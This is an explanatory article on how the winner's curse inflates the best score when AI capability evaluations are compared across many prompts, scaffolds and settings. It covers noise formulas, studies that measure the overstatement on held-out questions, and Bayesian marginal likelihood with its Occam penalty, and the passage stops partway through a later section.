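# Bayesian model selection and overfitting when AI capability evaluations are compared across many configurations

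## Evaluation setups, noisy scores and Bayes' rule

A capability evaluation tests how well an AI system, such as a language model with its tools, performs a set of tasks. Evaluators can set up the same test in many ways, such as by rewording the instructions or letting the system search the web, and each choice can change the score. An evaluator who tries many setups and reports the highest score will usually overstate what the system can do, because that score tends to reflect luck as well as a good setup.

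Bayesian model selection is a statistical method for choosing between competing explanations of the same data. It penalizes explanations flexible enough to fit almost anything, which gives some protection against overfitting, the mistake of treating accidents in the data as regularities. It is less clear that this protection extends to the best of many evaluation scores, because there luck enters through the choice of setup rather than through fitting a flexible formula.

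### What a configuration contains

A *configuration* is one complete evaluation setup. It includes the prompt, the tools and the scaffold, which is the software that runs the AI system in a loop and carries out its tool calls. It also includes the sampling settings (such as temperature, which controls how random the system's word choice is), the reasoning effort, the token budget, the number of attempts at each task, the grader and the subset of tasks. The choice of host can also matter, because companies that host the same language model may serve it with different context lengths or at different numerical precision, according to *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. Safeguards can matter too. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the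 same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, so the two could score differently on a test in either field.

Scores from late 2026 are often published with part of the configuration. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine evaluations, and its page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives that system 65 points under the label "Max, Default Fallback". "Max" is the reasoning effort, and "Fallback" refers to a second system that answers prompts the first one refuses. Claude Opus 4.8 was the fallback for the earlier Claude Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of Fable 5, reports that its standing dropped significantly where testers scored refusals as failures or measured the two systems separately.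 Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guesses 59% of the time when it does not know the answer, and gives its coding results at the same effort with OpenAI's Codex scaffold.

Access to tools raises scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with them, according to figures that the software company Vellum took from Anthropic's launch post. Claude Opus 5 scored 56.6% without tools and 63.6% with them. Fable 5.1 therefore led by 4.3 points without tools and by 1.4 with them, so even a comparison between two AI systems depends on the evaluation setup.

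Testing a model "with tools" involves many settings that an evaluator could choose differently. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page of notes on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, lists those for one test: web search, page fetching, code execution, tool calls from within programs, a context condensed every 50,000 tokens up to a total of 3 million, a blocklist of websites known to discuss the exam, and Claude Opus 4.6 as the grader. The model scored 64.7% with this setup and 56.8% without tools.

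The choice of tasks is also part of the configuration. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 53 points on its index at maximum effort. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the same system 57 points at the same effort, after replacing or upgrading several of the evaluations in the index.

### The score table and sampling noise

The results of an evaluation can be arranged in a *score table*, with tasks as rows and configurations as columns. In the simplest case, each cell holds a 1 for a solved task or a 0 for a failed one, and a configuration's score is the average of its column. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, is built around such tables because a pair of averages alone leaves out information an analyst needs to judge them. It describes an evaluation's result as a noisy estimate of an underlying quantity.

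NIST's *New Report*, a summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy across the broader universe of similar questions. People who speak of a system's capability normally mean the second. A configuration's *true score* is therefore the average it would reach over an unlimited supply of tasks like those in the test, and *sampling noise* is the difference between its measured score and its true score.

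Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out how large this noise is by treating the tasks as a random draw from an unseen "super-population". Some of the noise comes from the draw itself, since a test may happen to contain easier tasks than usual. The rest comes from the AI system, which can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If x is the system's chance of solving a randomly drawn task and σ² is the variance of its result on that task, then over n tasks

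variance of the score = (variance of x + average σ²) / n.

If the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first term is 1/12 and the second is 1/6, so two-thirds of the variance comes from the system's inconsistency. Running every task twice removes a third of the total variance, but no number of repeats can remove more than two-thirds, because repeats don't reduce the variance from the choice of tasks. Setting the temperature to zero does not reliably reduce the variance either. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that outputs still vary at that setting, for example because of how a provider batches requests, and Miller gives a true/false example in which the change triples the smallest variance an evaluator can reach.

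When the system attempts each pass/fail task once, the two terms combine into a familiar formula. The *standard error*, which is the standard deviation of the noise, is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the true score, or in practice an estimate of it. To halve the standard error an evaluator needs four times as many tasks. The evaluations listed in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* range from 40 tasks to 3,000. For a system with a true score of 60%, a single run through 40 tasks has a standard error of 7.7 points, and a single run through 3,000 has one of 0.9. (The firm runs the 40-task test five times, which helps with the system's inconsistency but not with the small number of tasks.) The formula also assumes that tasks are independent of each other. Where many questions hang on the same passage of text it can be far too optimistic: on the reading test DROP,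 Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for the grouping, against 0.44 without it.

Noise of this size is large compared with the gaps that people discuss. On an agent benchmark run by the company Mercor in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 45.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 42.5%, each at maximum effort, with one attempt per task and the same scaffold. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* gives margins of 4.1 and 4.0 points for those scores, both wider than the 2.5-point gap between them. The research group Epoch AI compared developers' scores on the science test GPQA Diamond with scores from its own runs. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the developer reported 86.4% and Epoch measured 84.8%, with a standard error of 2.6 points. Chance alone could explain a difference that small, although the two setups may also have differed.

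### Overfitting when nobody trains anything

In machine learning, overfitting usually happens during training. Training adjusts a system's parameters to fit a set of examples, including some of their peculiarities, and the system then does worse on new examples. An evaluator who compares configurations adjusts the setup instead of the parameters, but the setup can overfit a finite task set in much the same way. The prompt that scored highest on 200 tasks may be a better prompt. It may also have suited those particular tasks, or the system may have happened to answer well on that run. Only the first advantage would carry over to a new set of tasks.

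The Network's guidance names two ways to misjudge a system during *capability elicitation*, the search for a setup that brings out what the system can do. One is to search too little, because a prompt that works badly with a given system reveals little about what the system could do with a better one. The other is overfitting, so the guidance tells evaluators to report results on tasks they did not use for tuning. It calls failure to do so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation".

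Trying more configurations gives the evaluator more chances to find a truly better one and more chances to find one that scored well by luck. The *selected score*, the highest score among the configurations, combines both gains. The *winner's curse* is the average amount by which the selected score exceeds the selected configuration's true score. It depends on the noise, the number of configurations tried and the kind of configurations they were. Giving a system web search may well change its true score by several points, but twenty rewordings of one prompt may hardly change it, in which case their ranking is mostly luck.

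### Bayes' rule

Separating skill from luck requires some view of which true scores were plausible in the first place. Bayesian statistics makes that view explicit. It begins with a *prior*, a probability for each possible value of the unknown quantity before the data come in. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed data if a given value were the true one. Bayes' rule combines them into a *posterior*, the probability of each value once the data are in:

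posterior probability = prior probability × likelihood / probability of the data.

Suppose an evaluator has written a new prompt and thinks its true score is either 50% or 70%. Most of the evaluator's earlier prompts were ordinary, so the evaluator assigns a prior probability of 0.8 to 50% and 0.2 to 70%. In a trial run on 10 tasks, the system solves 8. The probability of solving exactly 8 is 0.233 if the true score is 70% and 0.044 if it is 50%. Multiplying each by its prior gives 0.047 and 0.035, which sum to 0.082. The posterior probability that the true score is 70% is therefore 0.047 / 0.082, or about 57%.

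Solving 8 out of 10 tasks is more than five times as likely under the better value, but the posterior probability of that value is only slightly above 50% because the sceptical prior treats good prompts as rare. With an even prior, the same result would give 84%. More data reduce the prior's influence. If 16 out of 20 tasks are solved, the posterior rises to 88% even with the sceptical prior.

The 0.082 in the denominator is the *marginal likelihood*, the probability of the result under the evaluator's assumptions, averaged over the prior. Bayesian model selection uses this number to compare sets of assumptions.

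In Bayesian model selection, a *statistical model* is a set of assumptions that gives a probability to every possible table of scores. It is not an AI system such as Claude Fable 5.2, which engineers also call a model. Two statistical models can describe the same runs of the same AI system. One might assume that 20 configurations of the system share a single true score and that every difference in the table is noise, while another might let each configuration have its own true score. Evidence for the second would be a reason to think that the setup matters, but it would not show which configuration is best or how good it is.

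### Twenty configurations of one system

One example shows how the different corrections behave. An evaluator tests one AI system under 20 configurations. Each configuration gets one attempt at each of 200 pass/fail tasks, and the evaluator reports the best of the 20 scores.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Configurations | 20 |
| Tasks per configuration | 200 |
| Average of the 20 scores (treated as known) | 60% |
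| Standard deviation of the 20 scores | 4.0 points |
| Best score | 68% (136 tasks solved) |
| Standard error of each score | 3.46 points |

The formula above gives a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.0346, or 3.46 percentage points. At a score of 68% it would give 3.30 points, but the example uses 3.46 for every configuration, which makes little difference. If all 20 configurations had a true score of exactly 60%, noise alone would give their measured scores a standard deviation of about 3.46 points. The standard deviation in the table is only slightly larger, at 4.0 points, so much of the top configuration's 8-point lead over the average could be luck.

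The example makes two simplifying assumptions. It treats the 60% average as known, although that average has a standard error of about 0.8 points if the 20 scores vary independently. It also assumes that they do vary independently, which is less realistic. When configurations are tested on the same 200 tasks, an unusually easy set raises all their scores together. This doesn't change their order, so it matters less for picking a winner. Miller gives the formula for the standard error of a difference between two scores on shared tasks. If the configurations' task results have a correlation of 0.5, that standard error falls from 4.90 points to 3.46. An evaluator who ran all 20 configurations on one task set would therefore have a somewhat more reliable ranking than the example allows, but a less reliable average.

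## The best score among many: what it measures and how far it overstates

The best of the 20 configurations in the example solved 68% of its tasks, while the average configuration solved 60%. How much of an overestimate 68% is depends on which quantity the evaluator wants to estimate. There are at least four candidates, and they can differ by several percentage points.

### Four things a best score could estimate

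The *true score of the chosen configuration* matters to someone who will keep using that exact configuration. A company that has tried 20 prompts for its customer-service assistant and picked one wants to know how often that prompt will work on next month's requests, and doesn't need the scores of the other 19.

The *highest true score in the set* matters to anyone who wants to know what the system could do with the best of these configurations. The configuration with the highest true score may not have the highest measured score, since it can have an unlucky run.

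The *average true score over the configurations* suits a comparison between AI systems when there is no reason to favor one configuration, for example because users will write their own prompts. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), a study of how much agent benchmarks depend on scaffolds, recommends testing several scaffolds when the aim is to evaluate the underlying language model. If people will deploy the model and scaffold together, the evaluator can treat the scaffold as part of the system being tested.

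The *performance of the whole procedure* is the average score an evaluator would get by rerunning the whole search on new samples of tasks and testing each configuration it returns on fresh tasks. Evaluators need this quantity when they are choosing between two search methods, or when they will run the same search again for every new system. It averages over all the configurations the search might have picked, unlike the true score of the chosen configuration, which describes that configuration alone.

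If every configuration has the same true score, all four quantities are equal, and any excess of the selected score over that true score is due to luck. This case is also the easiest to calculate.

### The excess when all configurations are equally good

Suppose that K configurations share a true score p, and that each measured score has independent, normally distributed noise with standard error s. Each measured score is then p + s × z, where z is a draw from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The configuration with the largest z wins, so

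expected best score = p + s × m(K),

where m(K) is the average value of the largest of K standard normal draws.

To find m(K), note that the largest of K draws lies below some value z only if all K draws do. If Φ(z) is the probability that one draw lies below z, the probability for all of them is Φ(z) multiplied by itself K times. Differentiating gives the probability density of the largest draw, and averaging z over that density gives

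m(K) = ∫ z × K × φ(z) × Φ(z)^(K−1) dz,

where φ is the standard normal density. A computer evaluates this integral easily. With a true score of 60% and 200 tasks, so that s is 3.46 points, the results are:

| Configurations tried | m(K) | Excess due to luck (points) | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 60.0% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.0 | 64.0% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 6.5 | 66.5% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.7 | 68.7% |

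The excess here is the winner's curse. An evaluator who tried 20 equally good prompts should expect the best of them to score about 66.5%. The 68% in the example is only 1.5 points higher, and the best of 20 equally good prompts would score 68% or more about one time in five.

The excess grows slowly with the number of configurations. It is already 4 points with five configurations, and going from 20 to 100 adds only 2.2 points. A common approximation, √(2 ln K), describes the growth for very large K but is much too high for ordinary searches. Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that it gives 1.67 for four candidates, where the correct figure is 1.03.

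Adding tasks helps more than dropping configurations. The excess is proportional to s, so quadrupling the number of tasks halves it, to 3.2 points for 20 configurations. To get the same reduction on 200 tasks, the evaluator would have to cut the search from 20 configurations to about four. K must be the size of the whole *candidate set*, which is every configuration the evaluator could have reported, including any that someone ran but never published.

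### Shared tasks reduce the excess

Configurations tested on the same tasks have part of their noise in common. If every pair of measured scores has the same correlation r, each score can be written as

p + s × (√r × c + √(1 − r) × e),

where c is a single standard normal draw that all configurations share and e is a separate draw for each one. The shared draw averages zero and leaves the order unchanged, so only the separate draws produce an excess:

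excess = s × √(1 − r) × m(K).

With a correlation of 0.5, the excess for 20 configurations falls from 6.5 points to 4.6. The shared noise remains, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

Results from coding agents give some indication of how large r is. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three language models under three scaffolds on the same 642 programming tasks. The task accounted for 32% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the language model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. That suggests a correlation of about a third, which would cut the excess by 18%. Results from two prompts for a single system are probably more strongly correlated, because they share the system's strengths and weaknesses as well as the difficulty of the tasks.

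A simulation in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) supports the formula. It gave every configuration the same true score of 59.6% and tested them all on the same 500 tasks of varying difficulty. These settings imply a correlation of about 0.23, for which the formula predicts an excess of 2.2 points with 5 configurations, 3.6 with 20 and 4.3 with 50. The simulated excesses were 2.3, 3.7 and 4.0 points.

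The same simulation included a second AI system that was exactly as good but had only three configurations to choose from. When the first system also had three, it won the comparison of best scores 48% of the time, as expected for equally good systems. With 50 configurations, it won 94% of the time. Ordinary error bars don't correct for this. In a related simulation, Zhang and colleagues put a standard 95% interval around the best of 50 scores and found that it contained the true score only 49% of the time. The intervals were wide enough but were centered too high, and every interval that missed the true score was above it.

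### The excess when configurations differ

Real configurations usually differ somewhat. Their *true spread*, written t, is the standard deviation of their true scores. If those true scores also follow a normal distribution, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(s² + t²), and the expected lead of the best one over the average is m(K) times that. Part of the lead is real. On average the real share is t² / (s² + t²), and the rest is noise, so

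winner's curse = m(K) × s² / √(s² + t²).

Hu and Tang derive a version of this formula that allows for shared noise. In that version, s covers only the noise specific to each configuration. The following table applies the formula to 20 configurations with independent noise, an average true score of 60% and a standard error of 3.46 points throughout.

| Average over many repetitions | No true spread | True spread of 2 points | True spread of 5 points |
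|---|---|---|---|
| Average true score | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| True score of the chosen configuration | 60.0% | 61.9% | 67.7% |
| Highest true score in the set | 60.0% | 63.7% | 69.3% |
| Selected score | 66.5% | 67.5% | 71.4% |
| Winner's curse (points) | 6.5 | 5.6 | 3.7 |

The second row also gives the performance of the whole procedure, because these are averages over many repetitions of the search. The middle column matches the running example, in which the measured scores had a standard deviation of 4.0 points. In that example, a search over 20 configurations appears to gain 7.5 points but actually gains about 2.

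On average, the selected score overstates even the highest true score in the set, unless noise never changes which configuration wins. This doesn't depend on the normal distribution. The measured score of the truly best configuration is correct on average, and the selected score is never lower than that measured score and is higher whenever noise makes another configuration win.

### Searching for the best setup on purpose

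Safety evaluators elicit capabilities mainly because searching too little can lead them to underestimate a dangerous system. An evaluator who understates a system's ability to help someone break into a computer network, for example, may contribute to its release without the safeguards it needs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Science of Evaluations* page presents the institute's July 2025 protocol for elicitation experiments as a way of calibrating risk assessment, which makes elicitation part of that assessment.

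The average over configurations can be a less accurate estimate of the best configuration's true score than the selected score is. With a true spread of 5 points, the average understates the best configuration by more than 9 points, while the selected score overstates it by about 2. With a true spread of 2 points, the average is too low and the selected score too high by the same amount, just under 4 points.

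Users may find better setups than any the evaluator tried, but the upward bias is a poor safety margin for this because its size doesn't depend on how good those untried setups are. Running 800 tasks instead of 200 halves the noise and so shrinks the bias, but leaves users just as able to find a better prompt. The bias is also largest when the configurations hardly differ, which is when further searching of the same kind is least likely to help. If a safety case needs a margin for untried setups, the evaluator can add one explicitly and justify its size.

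### How far scaffolds and prompts move scores

The winner's curse can explain a little of the best score's lead or all of it, depending on how large the true differences between configurations are relative to the noise. Published differences between scaffolds range from almost nothing to tens of points.

Some score differences between scaffolds are large. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% under a standardized scaffold and 55.4% under Anthropic's Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). The same paper cites differences between scaffolds of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified, an older set. Among language models that appeared on the public SWE-bench leaderboard with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 15.6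 points, according to *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026).

The more controlled comparison by Dan and colleagues found much smaller gaps between scaffolds. They gave each combination one attempt at each of the 642 tasks, blocked access to the rest of the internet and applied the same time limit. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were solving at least 95% of the tasks, which left little room for a scaffold to help.

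Noise inflates all of these gaps, because the gap between best and worst includes the good luck of one and the bad luck of the other. Three equally good scaffolds with independent noise would show an average gap of 1.69 standard errors, or 1.3 points at a 96% pass rate on 642 tasks. The gaps for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are therefore about what noise alone would produce, but Inkling's is far too large for that. On the SWE-bench leaderboard, five combinations of language model and scaffold appeared more than once, and their scores differed by a median of 5.4 points between submissions. That is about a third of the median gap between scaffolds, although changes to the scaffolds between submissions may account for some of the difference.

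With very few tasks, noise dominates the differences between scores. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing only the scaffold moved a system's score by up to 26.7 points on a 15-task customer-service test, a difference of four tasks. When the researchers reran one combination unchanged, its score went from 73.3% to 86.7%.

The choice of scaffold can also change which language model looks best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* measured how closely different scaffolds agree when ranking the same language models on the same tasks, on a scale where 1 means full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, though the second figure could be anything from almost 0 to 0.58. How well one scaffold's ranking predicts the rankings from others may therefore depend on the benchmark.

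### The winning prompt changes with the sample of tasks

Prompts that differ mainly in wording are a harder case than scaffolds, because their true scores tend to differ less. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested how often the same prompt ranks first. They wrote 20 prompts each for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They ran three small open-weight models (Mistral-7B, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B) on five random samples each of 50, 100 and 200 questions. Within each sample, they tested every prompt on the same questions.

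The overall order of the prompts became fairly stable as the samples grew. On GSM8K, the average rank correlation between two samples was between 0.46 and 0.76 with 50 questions, depending on the system, and between 0.67 and 0.91 with 200. On MMLU it rose from between 0.28 and 0.56 to between 0.60 and 0.86. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two samples put all 20 prompts in the same order.)

The winning prompt was much less stable. The same prompt came first in more than three of the five samples in only one of the 18 combinations of system, benchmark and sample size. With samples of 200 questions, Mistral on MMLU had a different winner in each of the five samples, and Qwen on MMLU had four different winners even though its rankings had a correlation of 0.86.

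These results are consistent because a rank correlation rises when the bad prompts are ranked correctly, which is easy. Du and colleagues found that the instability came mainly from prompts with similar average scores. Choosing the wrong one of these lowers real performance only slightly, but the reported score can still be too high. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) reports that near-ties on leaderboards of AI systems also remain hard to rank after a correction for the winner's curse.

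Du and colleagues also tried a more cautious selection rule, which subtracts a penalty from each prompt's average score if the score varied a lot between samples. They chose a prompt using four samples and tested it on the fifth. The cautious rule did better than the plain average in six of the 18 combinations, worse in four and the same in eight. Its largest gain was for Qwen on GSM8K with 50 questions, from 22.8% to 31.2%. This is weak evidence that the rule helps, because each combination had only five samples and the results varied a lot between them.

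### Overstatement measured on unused questions

Unstable winners imply a winner's curse, but measuring it requires scoring the chosen configuration on questions that weren't used to choose it. Hu and Tang did this for AI systems that improve their own instructions. In each round, a small Qwen system wrote four new versions of its current instruction, scored them on a selection set and kept the best one if it beat the current version. All 20 rounds used the same selection set. Hu and Tang then scored the final instruction on 600 other questions.

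With a selection set of 16 questions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on that set than on the other questions, depending on the task and the system. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Because these gaps come from many rounds of selection on the same questions, the first round is closer to a direct test of the formula for a single choice. In that round, the scores of the instructions the system kept were overstated by an average of 9.1 points with 16 questions and 3.2 with 64, and the researchers' model predicted 9.0 and 3.8. The agreement holds only on average. In one of the settings with 16 questions, the overstatement was 1.9 points, while the model predicted 5.9.

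Prompt-optimization software has the same problem. Hu and Tang tested GEPA, a program that rewrites prompts in response to failures. They started it from a prompt that was already good and gave it 16 questions for choosing among its candidates. On those questions it appeared to gain 25 points on each of two tasks, but on unused questions the gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. An evaluator who saw only the optimizer's own scores would have thought that a nearly finished search was still making rapid progress.

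### The SIREN study

Zhang and colleagues made the performance of the whole procedure their target. In their definition, a tuner with a budget B searches for a good configuration using a sample D of development tasks and returns a configuration a(B, D). The target is

θ(B) = average score of a(B, D) on a fresh task,

where the average runs over fresh tasks, development samples and the randomness of the tuner. The best score observed during the search estimates something else, because the tasks that produced the score also chose the configuration.

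Their experiments tested 11 open-weight systems on the Math and Law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Two tuners, random search and DSPy, searched for better prompts. DSPy is a software framework that has the system propose instructions for itself. Each tuner ran at four budgets, from 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens. Each run used 100 questions and produced a shortlist of ten configurations for random search or six for DSPy. A separate pool of 1,251 Math questions or 1,101 Law questions was available for reporting. Combining the systems, subjects, tuners and budgets gives 176 cases.

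The simplest way to report a result is to score every shortlisted configuration on the whole pool of questions and publish the highest score, which the researchers call the naive maximum. Their alternative, SIREN, randomly splits the pool into two halves. It scores the configurations on one half and converts those scores into weights, with higher weights for better configurations. It then uses the weights to average the configurations' scores on the other half, so each split uses separate questions for weighting and measurement. SIREN reports the mean over ten random splits.

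Zhang and colleagues compared both methods with a reference value, the average result of 100,000 random splits. They also checked whether each method correctly showed if the tuned system beat the same system with its default prompt.

| Subject and tuner | Naive maximum: mean excess (points) | Naive maximum: wrong verdicts | SIREN: mean error (points) | SIREN: wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
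| Math, random search | +3.06 | 23 of 44 | −0.01 | 2 of 44 |
| Math, DSPy | +1.43 | 11 of 44 | −0.05 | 1 of 44 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | 29 of 44 | +0.08 | 2 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | 4 of 44 | −0.20 | 4 of 44 |

The naive maximum was wrong in 67 of the 176 cases, and SIREN was wrong in 9. Taken at face value, this would mean that publishing the best score often makes a useless search look successful.

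Much of the difference, however, comes from the choice of reference. The reference uses SIREN's *soft* selection rule, which spreads weight over the whole shortlist, while an evaluator who publishes the maximum uses a *hard* rule, which takes only the top configuration. In these experiments, the soft rule made each weight proportional to e raised to the power of the score, with scores between 0 and 1, so a higher score added little weight. If one configuration out of ten scores 10 points higher than the other nine, it receives a weight of 10.9%, instead of the 10% it would get if all scores were equal. The reference is therefore close to the average over the shortlist, and the naive maximum would exceed it even without noise.

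For Qwen2.5-7B on Math, with random search and the smallest budget, the reference was 21.3%, the naive maximum 32.4% and the default prompt 32.5%. Noise could not produce an 11-point gap on 1,251 questions. With ten equally good configurations, a true score of 30% and independent noise, the winner's curse would be about 2 points. The shortlist must have contained some poor prompts that pulled down the average but that nobody would have deployed. The mean gap of 3.06 points for Math with random search is also above what the formula gives for luck alone.

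Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the rules differ, and they tested each method against a target that matched its own rule. In that test, the naive maximum was too high by only 0.22 points on average and gave 11 wrong verdicts out of 176, the same number as SIREN, so the change of rule accounts for most of the 67 wrong verdicts. But 0.22 points is not a good estimate of the winner's curse either, because the calculation treated the observed score table as the whole population of tasks. A prompt that happened to suit those particular questions counted as truly better, and any luck in the original table went into both the estimate and the target.

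A smaller experiment came closer to the original target by running the tuner again on new development questions. It used one system, Qwen3-8B, on Law, with five development samples and two runs of the tuner on each. On 200 held-out questions, the tuner's returned configurations scored 35.2% on average, and the soft rule scored 34.4%. SIREN's estimate from a single run was 35.0%. The 95% interval for the difference between that run's soft rule and the tuner's returned configurations ran from −3.0 to +1.9 points, which is too wide to show that an estimate for the soft rule can substitute for an estimate of the whole procedure's performance.

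## The marginal likelihood and its automatic penalty on flexible models

The size of the winner's curse depends on how much the configurations' true scores differ, which evaluators rarely know. In the running example, the 20 scores have a standard deviation of 4.0 points, while noise alone would produce about 3.46. Bayesian model selection can test whether this small excess is evidence of real differences. It compares how probable the observed scores are if all the configurations are equally good with how probable they are if some configurations are better than others.

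### Averaging over the prior

The marginal likelihood is the denominator in Bayes' rule, the likelihood averaged over the prior. For a parameter θ with a continuous range of possible values, such as a configuration's true score, the average is an integral:

marginal likelihood = ∫ p(data | θ) × p(θ) dθ.

In the earlier example, where a new prompt's true score was either 50% or 70%, the integral was a sum of two terms and equaled 0.082. Rasmussen and Ghahramani, in *Occam's Razor*, describe the marginal likelihood as the probability of generating the observed data from randomly selected parameter values. Values that fit badly lower this average probability, even if other values fit very well.

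The *Bayes factor* is the ratio of two statistical models' marginal likelihoods for the same data. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, give the rule for using it:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds.

If two hypotheses are equally probable beforehand and the Bayes factor is 3, the favored one has a posterior probability of 75%. With more than two hypotheses, the posterior probability of each is its prior probability times its marginal likelihood, divided by the sum of these products over all the hypotheses. Kass and Raftery also offer a rough verbal scale, on which a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is "not worth more than a bare mention", 3 to 20 is positive evidence, 20 to 150 is strong, and anything higher is very strong.

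A Bayes factor can also support the hypothesis that the configurations are equal. An ordinary significance test can't, because it may fail to reject equality either when the configurations are equal or when there are too few tasks to detect a difference.

### Why flexibility has a cost

MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Interpolation*, explains why the marginal likelihood penalizes flexible statistical models. The probabilities that a statistical model assigns to all possible data sets must sum to one. A flexible model spreads its probability over many data sets, so it assigns less to each than a rigid model assigns to the few on which it concentrates. When one of those few occurs, the rigid model has the higher marginal likelihood.

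For example, a test of 10 tasks has 11 possible results, from 0 to 10 correct. Suppose a rigid statistical model fixes the true score at 60%, and a flexible one treats every true score from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The flexible model gives each result a probability of 1/11 when averaged over its prior.

| Tasks solved | True score fixed at 60% | Any true score equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 5.5% | 36.4% |
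| 4 to 8 | 89.9% | 45.5% |
| 9 or 10 | 4.6% | 18.2% |

If the system solves 8 of 10 tasks, that result has a probability of 12.1% under the rigid statistical model, which fixes the true score at 60%, and 9.1% under the flexible one. The Bayes factor is 1.3 in favor of the rigid model, although the system scored 80%. Comparing best fits would instead favor the flexible model, because it includes a true score of 80%, which makes 8 successes 2.5 times as probable as a true score of 60% does. But it also includes true scores such as 10% and 30%, which make 8 successes very improbable. With 9 tasks solved, the Bayes factor favors the flexible statistical model by more than two to one.

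This loss of marginal likelihood is called the *Occam penalty*, after Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. The penalty is automatic because it follows from averaging the likelihood over the prior instead of picking the best-fitting value, so nobody adds a separate term for complexity.

Murray and Ghahramani (2005), in *A note on the evidence and Bayesian Occam's razor*, checked MacKay's argument by computing the probability of every possible data set in a small problem. They took nine points on a grid, each with one of two labels, which gives 512 possible data sets. They compared a statistical model that treats all 512 as equally likely with one-, two- and three-parameter versions of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes/no label. The three-parameter version spread its probability over more data sets than the simpler versions did, so it assigned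 lower probability to data that they could also explain.

### The ratio of posterior width to prior width

MacKay also derived an approximation that shows how large the penalty is. If the data pin a parameter down to a narrow range, the product of likelihood and prior has a single sharp peak. The marginal likelihood is the area under that peak, or roughly its height times its width. The height is the best-fit likelihood times the prior density. For a prior that is uniform over some range, the density is one divided by the prior's width, so

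marginal likelihood ≈ best-fit likelihood × (posterior width / prior width).

The ratio of widths is the *Occam factor*. MacKay interprets it by treating the statistical model as a set of equally plausible submodels, only one of which remains plausible given the data. The Occam factor is one divided by the number of submodels.

Suppose an evaluator names one configuration before the test and thinks its true score could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. The configuration then solves 68% of 200 tasks. That result is 14.4 times as probable if the true score is 68% as it is if the true score is 60%. The posterior has an effective width of 8.7 points (the standard error of 3.46 times √(2π)), and the prior has a width of 40. The Occam factor is the ratio of these widths, 0.22, so the Bayes factor against a true score of exactly 60% is 14.4 × 0.22, or about 3.1. An 8-point lead, though more than two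 standard errors, is therefore rather weak evidence even for a configuration chosen in advance.

MacKay's formula is approximate, but Rougier and Priebe (2019), in *The exact form of the 'Ockham factor' in model selection*, found a version that holds exactly. They rearranged Bayes' rule at the peak of the posterior to get

log marginal likelihood = log best-fit likelihood − log(posterior density / prior density).

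They call the subtracted term *flexibility*. It is large when the data concentrate a prior that was spread thinly.

Neither version counts parameters. In Murray and Ghahramani's study, the statistical model that gives all 512 data sets equal probability has no parameters, yet it spreads its probability as widely as possible. They conclude that "parameter counting has no real meaning". Rasmussen and Ghahramani show that a model with many parameters need not be penalized heavily. They fitted sums of waves to 24 noisy points from a step function. When waves of every frequency had equally wide priors, the marginal likelihood peaked at about six frequencies and then fell. When the priors were narrower at higher frequencies, adding more waves barely lowered the marginal likelihood.

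### Explaining the data and predicting new data

A high marginal likelihood doesn't guarantee good predictions. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) explains why by writing the marginal likelihood as the probability a model assigns to the first data point, times the probability it assigns to the second given the first, and so on. This product counts early predictions, made from little data, as much as late ones.

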